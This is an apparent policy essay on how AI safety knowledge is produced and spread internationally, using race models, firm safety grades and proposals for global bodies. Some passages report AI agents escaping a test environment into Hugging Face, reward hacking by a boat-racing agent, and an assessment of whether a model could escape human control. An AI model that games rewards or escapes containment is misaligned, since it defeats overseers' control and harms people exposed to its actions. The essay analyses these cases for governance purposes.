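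Developers also take up some kinds of safety knowledge faster than others. Concordia AI tests models itself, and the headline of its May 2026 summary in *AI Safety in China* was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. *A Safety Report* found a similar pattern in general models from several countries. GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 92% of the time on average and Gemini 3 Pro 88%. Most of the models did well at refusing openly harmful requests, which is the behaviour that customers, journalists and regulators can most easily check, but Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored only 45% on a test of social bias.

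The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best comparison of Western and Chinese firms. Seven experts graded nine firms on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. The scores below run from 0 to 4.3 (A+).

| Firm | Home country | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for current harms | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
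| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, American-owned | 2.01 | C | C | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | 0.88 | D- | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | C- | D- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The three failing firms come from three continents, so a careless developer needn't be Chinese. Under the weakest-link rule, Anthropic's better grade does little for global safety while three firms fail.

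The column for current harms is probably the closest measure of adoption, because it depends partly on how models perform in safety tests, though it also covers areas such as military use. The two higher-scoring Chinese firms do better in that column than Meta and xAI. Meta still ranks above them overall because it got higher grades for risk assessment, its safety framework, governance and information sharing. Neither Chinese firm has published a safety framework. xAI has published one, but the reviewers saw no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

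The index measures openness as well as safety. The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public documents and couldn't verify what the firms said. One indicator is whether a firm answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A firm could therefore use every known safety method and still get a poor grade if it kept quiet about them and opposed that call.

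Developers' promises are even weaker evidence of what they do than their grades are. The number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). But developers also promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to manage severe risks, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* judged that compliance was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise.

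More recent news from China is better. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column from 1 December, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, describing the model and its risks. The card included independent tests of the most serious dangers, a first for a major Chinese company. DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its latest Kimi model, Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages after security reviews, and Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed.

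This is fairly good evidence for relying on leaders. American firms had been publishing system cards for years, and Chinese firms have begun to do the same without a treaty or a global body. Thorbecke thinks pressure came from the debate abroad and from Beijing, which has announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. If so, the leaders supplied the method and a government at home gave firms a reason to use it. It is too early to tell how much has changed, because only a few firms have acted over a few weeks, and a system card can describe a badly protected model.

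### When the leader doesn't apply what it knows

The developer that knows the most about safety may not use that knowledge. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, and the company identified reward hacking as a main cause. Its researchers had known about that problem for ten years. In 2016 an OpenAI team that included Dario Amodei trained an agent to play a boat-racing game. Colville recounts that the agent found it could score more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same three targets than by finishing the race.

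The incident could mean either that OpenAI failed to apply a known remedy or that nobody has a good one. Alibaba's Qwen team took the second view in June, concluding that reward hacking inevitably results from training a system hard towards an imperfect goal. If so, K is low and more research is needed. But OpenAI didn't need to cure reward hacking to keep its agents inside the test environment. Containing untrusted software is an old problem, and the UK AI Security Institute had published advice on it a month before. So the containment failure looks more like an adoption problem, though the usual methods may also no longer be enough for an agent good at finding software flaws.

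The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment weeks earlier. OpenAI had an unusually broad evaluation suite and worked with many outside testers, but none of that was meant to show whether its test environments could contain its agents. A lapse at OpenAI also matters more than one at a small developer, because OpenAI's agents can do more once they escape.

Leaders may apply less of their safety knowledge when they face pressure from rivals. The same reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to agreed danger limits. In some cases, the new wording makes a pause depend on what competitors do.

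### How a race affects the use of safety methods

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the best-known model of this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team i has a fixed capability cᵢ and chooses a level of safety sᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest cᵢ − sᵢ wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability sᵢ and causes a disaster otherwise.

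A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.3 ahead and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the runner-up could choose 0.1 and win, and it would do so because a 10% chance of winning safely is better than nothing. The leader is secure only if it cuts its safety to 0.3, at which point the runner-up would lose even with no safety. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

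If e were 0.5, the leader could afford a safety of 0.6. The runner-up would have to go below 0.3 to win, and it already gets half of 0.6 by letting the leader win. So the winner's safety is

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is the leader's lead over the runner-up.

This formula explains the main results. Safety falls as enmity increases, and also as the number of teams grows, because the top two are then likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

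Teams' knowledge of one another's progress also raises the risk of disaster. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 1/n, where n is the number of teams. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five, lower in both cases than when everything is public. *Racing to the precipice* calls this result surprising, but the later *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that revealing capabilities publicly reduces risk except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

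In the model, a shared safety method reduces the progress a team must give up for each unit of safety from 1 unit to a smaller amount, k. The winner's safety becomes Δ / (k × e). In the example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, a method that halves the progress given up doubles the winner's safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) makes a similar point about the original model, in which teams give up a smaller proportion of their progress for safety when capability counts for more.

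But if the method also makes models more capable and the laggard gains more from it, the lead shrinks. If the method halves both the cost of safety and the lead, which falls to 0.15, the winner's safety stays at 0.3. If the lead falls to 0.1, the winner's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. In this model, sharing a method makes the world safer if it cuts the cost of safety by a larger factor than it cuts the lead. That depends on how much safety and capability overlap, as does whether a leader would want to share.

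A leader can also use its technology to persuade a rival to leave the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* describes a finding by Stafford and Trager, inspired by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that a leader has reason to share some technology with a laggard that agrees to stop racing, provided the two aren't too close. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and entering the race costs a laggard 5. With a 10% chance of winning, the laggard expects to gain 5 and would leave in return for technology worth 6. With a 45% chance, it expects to gain 40, and the leader might be unwilling to share technology worth more than that. Earlier work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also identified the gap between the leader and its competitors as one factor in how much risk a race creates.

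The Armstrong model leaves out a good deal. Capability is fixed, so a team can't get ahead by investing, and there is only one race with one finishing line. Safety is also always a burden in the model. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, disputed this, arguing that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. That is true of the methods that make chatbots follow instructions, but less true of precautions against rare disasters, which customers may never notice.

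There is some evidence that people behave as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development in a race against an opponent. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Their attitudes to risk alone didn't explain their choices. Players in a game may behave differently from company directors, but the result suggests that the developers furthest behind, on whom protection depends most, are also the least likely to accept a method that slows them down.

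### Safer steps and more of them

The Armstrong model has a single finishing line, so developers in it can't respond to a safer technology by doing more with it, as real developers can. Suppose that each new generation of models brings a 10% chance of a serious accident, and that a shared method halves it to 5%. If developers keep to the same pace, the risk halves. If they feel safer and release 2.5 generations in the time they would have taken to release one, the total risk is about 2.5 × 5% = 12.5%, more than before. The method does harm when the number of generations grows by a larger factor than the danger of each one falls, which in this example means more than doubling.

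Economists call this risk compensation, and Guest and colleagues cite Stafford, Trager and Dafoe for its application to AI. A newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, suggests a similar effect. In the model, two firms share the risk of a disaster and choose how fast to advance. They can keep racing for ever only if the risk is low. So a method that lowered the risk enough could start a race that fear had prevented.

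How strongly developers respond depends on what is holding them back. If a developer is short of chips or money, a safer method won't let it build models much faster, so nearly all the benefit remains. If it is holding back a finished model because it fears the danger, it could release the model soon after getting the method. Until recently the first case was probably much more common, but the second now happens too. Alibaba kept its strongest model closed, and Thorbecke reports that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic are said to be worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely.

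Guest and colleagues describe a related danger that can arise with only one developer. Suppose releasing a model would bring the developer 100 and everybody else nothing, while an accident would cost the developer 500 and everybody else 4,500. The developer counts only its own losses, so it releases the model if the chance of an accident is below 20%. For the world as a whole, a release is worthwhile only if the chance is below 2%.

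If a model has a 30% chance of causing harm, the developer doesn't release it and nobody is harmed. An alignment method that cuts the chance to 10% makes release profitable. On average, the developer gains 50 but the world loses 400. A second method that cuts the chance to 1% leaves the world 50 better off than no release would. Guest and colleagues call the range where release is profitable for the developer but bad for the world a dangerous valley. Here it runs from 2% to 20%. A little safety knowledge can be worse than none if it leaves a developer in that range.

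One reply is to continue the research, since more of it brings the chance below 2%. But the model is already in use while researchers look for the second method. Guest and colleagues prefer to change the constraints and incentives developers face. A regulator could refuse a licence to any model that is too risky for society, and strict security around model weights would limit how many reckless parties could release one. They also suggest a "Windfall Clause", under which developers would share out profits above a very high threshold. That might help in the Armstrong model too, because a team that expected a share of the winner's profits would be less averse to losing. This would lower e, and halving e doubles the winner's safety as long as the maximum isn't reached.

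### Other ways alignment work can backfire

Alignment work can also speed up capabilities more than safeguards. Training on people's ratings made GPT-4 more useful, so OpenAI could earn more from it and spend more on the next model. Researchers may also spend safety funding mainly on making models more capable. Warnings about powerful AI can attract people to build it, and Guest and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all began partly out of concern about its dangers.

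They doubt, though, that accidental discoveries add much, because so many people already try to improve capabilities on purpose. They advise public funders to choose work that reduces risk more than it increases usefulness. They also suggest sharing findings that could serve either purpose only with people who work on safeguards, but they accept that this will often be the wrong choice because it would make the findings harder to check and build on.

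Another danger is a false sense of security. People may relax because a model looks safe when it isn't, or because a method works on today's models, though it may fail on stronger ones. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became known for disturbing conversations. Microsoft could apparently have used existing methods to make it behave better. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, since the episode taught many people about alignment problems without doing much harm, and the existing methods might not have worked on later models.

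That argument would be dangerous as a general policy, because the next public failure might not be harmless. The practical advice is easier to accept: outside auditors should judge high-risk systems, researchers should say whether a method is likely to keep working as models improve, and developers should keep the power to withdraw a model.

Finally, alignment makes a system do what its developer intends, which is no help if the developer intends harm. A government that wanted to watch its whole population would find a well-aligned model more useful than an unreliable one. Under the combined rule, too, raising a laggard's share from 0.3 to 0.6 protects others only if the laggard wants to avoid harming them. A leader's published alignment methods would help a malicious developer carry out its project. Guest and colleagues suggest keeping such a developer away from large computing clusters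 and the weights of powerful models.

Guest and colleagues think funders can reduce all four problems enough for alignment work to be highly beneficial. The numbers above support this view as long as developers don't speed up too much in response and the research doesn't stop halfway. But several of the remedies, such as licences and control over computing clusters, need legal backing. A leading state can apply its law to firms within its borders and to buyers of its chips. It has much less power over a developer abroad that trains on other chips and releases its weights to everyone.

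## What a global body would add

A global body might help supply safety knowledge in five ways. It could share the cost of research, check findings in a way that rivals accept, summarise the evidence, help poorer countries apply it, and keep the supply going if a provider withdraws. It couldn't license a country's developers unless that country's government had agreed to it, and a leading state can't license developers in other countries either.

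*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives a longer list of eight functions. Four concern research and its spread: doing safety research, building agreement on risks and opportunities, developing advanced AI, and giving countries access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. The five jobs fall mostly in the first group, which covers the work a leader or a club is most likely to have done already.

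### Sharing the cost

A few leaders can share the cost of research without a global body. If a finding costs 110 and is worth 100, 30 and 10 to three states, the first two can agree to fund it together. The Alignment Project, which is funded by a small group of donors, works much like this.

States need a wider arrangement when no small group gains enough to pay. Suppose a finding costs 110 and is worth 10 to each of fourteen states. Eleven states splitting the cost would only break even, so at least twelve must contribute for the payers to gain, and every state would prefer to be one of the two that don't pay. A global body could ask all fourteen to pay just under 8 each, though it couldn't force them to.

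AI isn't much like that example at present. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Two states with that much at stake could afford a great deal of safety research between them, so sharing costs is a weak reason by itself for a global body. The case is stronger if members also pool computing power, engineers and access to models.

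### The AI Safety Project

Ho and colleagues proposed an institution that would do this, the AI Safety Project. They modelled it on CERN and ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France. The Project would have its own engineers, a large supply of computing power, and agreements with leading developers for access to their models. It would recruit leading experts, including people who don't yet work on safety, to study how to make advanced systems reliable and harder to misuse. Governments wouldn't have to run it, because much of the expertise is in firms and civil society.

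The Project would publish its safety findings for everyone. Members could own its other inventions jointly or license them cheaply, as CERN's members do, which would give states a reason to join and pay. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments, leading laboratories and civil society groups to start it. They wanted broad membership in the long run so that developers around the world would recognise the results.

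Ho and colleagues name two hurdles for the Project. One is efficiency, because the Project might draw safety researchers away from the firms that build the most advanced models. Researchers may do better work close to those models, and the firms need their own safety experts. Suppose a researcher inside a firm produces 10 units of knowledge a year, of which the firm publishes 4. At the Project, with less access to the models, the same person produces 6 units and publishes them all. Other developers gain 2 units and the firm loses 4. The move is worthwhile if the main danger comes from other developers, but not if it comes from the firm's own models. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold posts in both places.

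The second hurdle is access. People with access to a model might copy its weights, train an imitation on its answers or learn how the firm built it, so firms would be reluctant to grant it. A leak could also spread a dangerous technology. Ho and colleagues suggest limiting membership, dividing up sensitive information and reviewing results before publication. They also point out that some research needs less access. Researchers can develop tests through the paid interface that customers use. Interpretability research needs the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest model.

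Both hurdles have changed since 2023. AI agents can now do some of the research, so the Project might need fewer of the firms' staff, but the same firms own the best agents. Open models trail closed ones by only months, so the Project could study fairly advanced weights without anyone's permission. It would still struggle with the last stage, fitting a method to a leading commercial model, because that requires the owner's permission.

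Limiting membership also makes wide recognition less likely. If the firms admitted only researchers from countries they trusted, the Project would probably leave out Chinese institutions, whose agreement would do most to persuade Beijing. Ho and colleagues don't claim to have solved these problems, and they leave open whether the Project would be the best way to make technical progress on safety.

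ITER shows that rivals can build a laboratory together, but that it can take decades. The United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to produce the first plasma in 2016. The schedule announced in 2024 put the start of research in 2034. An AI laboratory could open much sooner because it needs chips and electricity rather than a new kind of reactor, but its member governments would still have to agree on who could see what.

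Later proposals have followed different models. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European research council for AI that would pool resources as CERN does. Its membership would be limited, and few of the leading developers are European. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* mentions a call for an international AI organisation modelled on Intelsat, the American-led consortium of governments that ran communications satellites from the 1960s.

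The UK AI Security Institute is the closest existing equivalent. Ho and colleagues mentioned its forerunner, then a proposed British taskforce, as a possible starting point for multilateral safety research. The institute's Alignment Project funds independent research but doesn't give grant holders a shared laboratory.

### Checking findings for both sides

No global body yet tests AI models. National institutes and private evaluators do the testing, and the closest thing to an international effort is the network of institutes founded in November 2024 by Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each member pays for its own institute. The members have run joint tests to see whether different institutes get the same result from the same model, beginning with a version of Meta's open Llama 3.1. The network's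 usefulness to countries outside it depends on whether they trust the members.

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that many developing countries depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit. The panel called for stronger independent evaluation, but its role is scientific rather than regulatory, according to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, so it can't order a firm to hand over a model.

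A global body that did test models would have to decide what to do when its members disagreed. Suppose it used the two biased testers from the earlier example, which flag 90% and 40% of unsafe models and, by the listener's estimate, 60% and 5% of safe ones. Suppose also that 30 of every 100 models are unsafe. If the body warned the public only when both testers flagged a model, it would flag about 11 of the unsafe models and 2 of the safe ones, so 84% of its warnings would be right.

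But it would also stay silent about 19 unsafe models. Silence would lower the probability that a model was unsafe from 0.30 to only 0.22, so a government that took it as approval would often be wrong. The body would do better to publish both verdicts. Its main contribution would then be to give the two testers the same model, questions and conditions, which American and Chinese institutes now lack.

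### Summarising the evidence

Two international reports already summarise the evidence, and one of them began as the project of a single leading country. After Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, its government organised the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and provided the secretariat. The first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 contributing experts, including a panel nominated by the European Union, the OECD, the United Nations and 30 countries, among them China and the United States. More than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition. One country did most of the organising and anyone can read the result, which largely fits the best-shot argument.

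The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does a similar job, but its authority comes from the General Assembly, which appointed its 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members come from every region, serve for three years and are independent of governments and companies. The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, covering seven areas from AI science to human rights (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). A fuller report is due in 2027.

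The panel's work feeds into an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) reports that governments, technology companies, academics and civil society met for two days in Geneva that July. Participants discuss the evidence, but the Dialogue does not test models or pay for research.

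Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the two summaries overlap in leadership as well as subject. The UN summary would add little for readers who already trust the British-led report, but it may still be worth having for governments that had no part in that report. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels must balance scientific independence with political legitimacy, and decline if they lose that balance.

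Ho and colleagues foresaw that difficulty in 2023. Climate scientists had a large body of research to summarise. One recent assessment, written by 234 scientists from 66 countries, drew on 14,000 papers. There is much less research on AI's most serious risks, so there is less evidence to keep political pressure from influencing experts chosen by governments. Ho and colleagues thought that looser advisory panels might respond faster. The UN panel did produce its first report within four months of meeting, but its members need evidence about unreleased models, and most of that evidence belongs to firms in a country that voted against their appointment.

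### Helping poorer countries

Leaders have less reason to help poorer countries use safety knowledge, because most of the benefit goes to people abroad. Suppose testing a model's safeguards in a regional language costs 1 and is worth 0.2 to each of the ten countries where people speak it. The test is worth 2 in total, but none of the ten would pay for it alone, and a leader whose citizens don't speak the language has no reason to pay. Such tests are needed. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, yet developers train models for only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages, and translation errors can affect medical diagnoses, as The Standard reports.

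Under the combined rule for discovery and use, this kind of help would add little to global protection, because few poorer countries have developers whose models could cause serious harm abroad. It would mainly protect people in those countries. Leaders already provide some help without trying to, since any ministry can download Inspect, but it needs staff who know how to use it. The World Health Organization (WHO) took on the same problem with polio vaccines.

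Ho and colleagues suggest a second institution, a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would buy or develop advanced AI and distribute it to countries the market serves badly. One of their models is Gavi, which helps low-income countries get vaccines. They doubt that access would be enough without education and infrastructure, and they see a risk of spreading dangerous systems along with useful ones.

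China has moved furthest towards a new global body in this area. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*), and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later. The news site Arab48 lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the members, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. No European Union member is on the list, and the United States didn't join.

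Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the organisation will be based in Shanghai and that its stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but gives no budget, staff numbers or programme of work. Many members will probably use advanced AI rather than build it, so training officials and testing models in local languages would suit the organisation. But Washington may see it as a way to spread Chinese models and standards, much as Beijing sees American safety proposals as a way to contain China. The organisation would then struggle to check findings for both sides.

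### Whether to put the work under one roof

The work is already scattered across several institutes, two scientific reports and a new organisation in Shanghai. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked at how centralised and scattered arrangements had worked in other fields. They define centralisation as putting the coordination, oversight or regulation of a set of issues under a single global institution, and treat it as a matter of degree.

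A central institution has more political power than several separate ones. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with the World Trade Organization. Environmental policy has no such central institution, and one result was that a treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged the use of chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. One institution is also cheaper to take part in than many, which matters most to small states and campaign groups. Several bodies would also have to compete for the same few machine-learning experts.

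Central institutions are slow to set up, however, and adding parties slows the process further. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. A central body also gives companies a single place to lobby, and if it fails publicly, it can discredit better proposals. Cihon and colleagues think that locking in a badly designed body could be worse than having none.

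The other objection is that a body can seldom have both wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations weak so that the United States could join without the Senate's approval. Similarly, after Canada and France proposed an international AI panel in 2018, the United States blocked it at the G7, and the talks moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

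If there are several institutions, states can pick the one most favourable to them, which may weaken rules but may also help them get round a deadlock. Several bodies may also coordinate on their own, as scattered trade agreements did before they came together in the World Trade Organization, though that took decades. Cihon and colleagues recommend monitoring whether AI institutions contradict one another, work together and fill gaps before deciding to centralise.

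Most of these arguments are about rules, and they apply to some kinds of safety knowledge more than others. A testing body has to choose between wide membership and strict rules, because Washington and Beijing would both have to give up some secrecy for a check to persuade them. A laboratory can avoid that choice because it can do useful research with only a few members. Slowness is a bigger problem for tests, since developers replace models within months, than for summaries, which experts can begin before governments agree on anything else.

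Leicht argues that building institutions before a crisis is nearly impossible. He thinks the United States needs little from other countries on AI and prefers bilateral deals. A Chinese-led effort would probably fail without equally strong American backing, because other countries would fear losing access to American chips and models. Middle powers have too little leverage to start one. Governments also disagree about how important AI is, and each time they change their minds they reopen earlier agreements, as happened with the European Union's AI Act.

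He expects narrow agreements in response to events, like the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which paused an arms race once Britain could no longer afford it, and the 2015 deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme. Governments should prepare by making sure officials in middle powers understand AI, and by drafting short, separable proposals that leaders could adopt in a crisis meeting.

The events of 2026 partly support Leicht. The most concrete agreement between Washington and Beijing was a channel for reporting AI incidents, which they announced two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But 29 countries joined a Chinese-led organisation despite the risk of American displeasure, and the UN set up its panel without waiting for a crisis. Neither body has yet bound anyone to anything, however. Leicht's argument is strongest against binding agreements and weaker against bodies that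 gather evidence. The preparation he recommends needs people who understand the technology and can brief many governments, and a small permanent body could do that job.

### When a provider nearly stopped paying

The last of the five jobs is to keep knowledge coming if the main provider withdraws. Software security nearly faced this problem in 2025.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is a good example of a leading state supplying something for everyone. It gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so a researcher in Tokyo and a bank in Lagos can be sure they mean the same flaw. The list dates from 1999. The American government pays for it through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and a non-profit, MITRE, runs it. Organisations around the world issue the numbers, and anyone can use them.

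In April 2025 MITRE's contract to run the CVE program was about to lapse. CISA extended it on the last evening, using an option that ran to 16 March 2026. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* puts the contract's value at $57.8 million, a small sum for any large government, so the problem was not that the program had become too expensive.

Alternatives appeared within hours. Some members of the programme's board announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to take over the work, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). Luxembourg's national computer security incident response centre launched a decentralised numbering system, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. The European Union opened its own database of flaws the following month.

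Casey Ellis, the founder of the security firm Bugcrowd, told Lyons of The Register that the result could be split standards, which would defeat the purpose of having a single number for each flaw. Unlike a second satellite navigation system, which made positioning more reliable, a second numbering system can make a list less useful. The best way to protect such a list is to have a second funder for it.

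The US government resolved the funding problem by continuing to pay for the CVE programme. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated their contract to remove the approaching expiry date, and that unnamed sources said the programme now had a protected line in CISA's budget. But even the programme's board has not seen the new contract, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*. In June 2026, lawmakers were planning to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials warned in August that rigid rules could make the programme less adaptable.

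The list now has a different problem, the volume of new entries. IT Pro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) reports more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for the year, partly because AI helps researchers find flaws. CISA published a plan that month to improve the quality of the records. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes experts who support the aim but doubt the plan. One objects that it doesn't address the growing share of records that lack an identifier software can read. Some also ask whether CISA, which has had budget cuts, should remain in charge.

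The episode partly supports relying on a leader. The American government also depends on the list, so it had its own reason to pay and did so within about a day. But users elsewhere had no say in the decision and still rely on a single government.

A second funder would reduce that risk only if it could cover the full cost alone. Suppose each funder has an independent 5% chance of withdrawing each year. A programme with one funder then has about a 40% chance of losing it within ten years. With two funders that could each cover the full cost, and a replacement found within a year of any withdrawal, the chance that both withdraw in the same year during the decade is about 2.5%. But if three funders each cover a third and the programme needs all of them, the chance that at least one withdraws within ten years is nearly 80%. Sharing the cost can make supply less secure unless members keep a reserve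 or can cover each other's shares.

Global bodies face the same danger. The United States, the WHO's largest donor, left it in January 2026. The WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. It survived with less money and fewer staff, whereas a programme with a single funder might have closed.

In AI safety, money would often be easier to replace than access to models. If OpenAI stopped paying into the Alignment Project, other donors could probably make up the difference, but they couldn't replace access to OpenAI's unreleased models if the firm withdrew it. A global body would be just as exposed to that loss, unless its members had legally required firms on their territory to provide access.

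### One leader, a club and a global body

The table compares the three arrangements on the five steps and on what happens if the main provider leaves. The last column describes what a well-designed global body could do, since no existing one does all of it.

| | One leader | Club of leaders | Global body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone pays | Yes, if its own gain covers the cost, but it stops too early | Can afford research that no member would fund alone | Can spread the cost most widely, but can't force states to pay |
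| One effort is enough | For ideas and software, but not for results or incidents abroad | Can back several approaches and test more models | Could also collect results and incident reports from outside the club, if states supply them |
| The finder shares | Shares general tools, and keeps what would help rivals | Shares more among members than with outsiders | Publishes its own work, but leaders may refuse it their most sensitive knowledge |
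| Others believe | They can check methods, but may doubt results on closed models | Members trust one another, and excluded rivals may not | Most credible, if rivals take part and it can test the models |
| Others use it | Can compel firms at home | Can compel firms in member states, if members agree | Can train and advise, but can compel only where states have given it the power |
| The main provider leaves | Published work remains, but updates may stop | Others can continue if they have the money and skills | Continues with a smaller budget, and may lose access to leading models |
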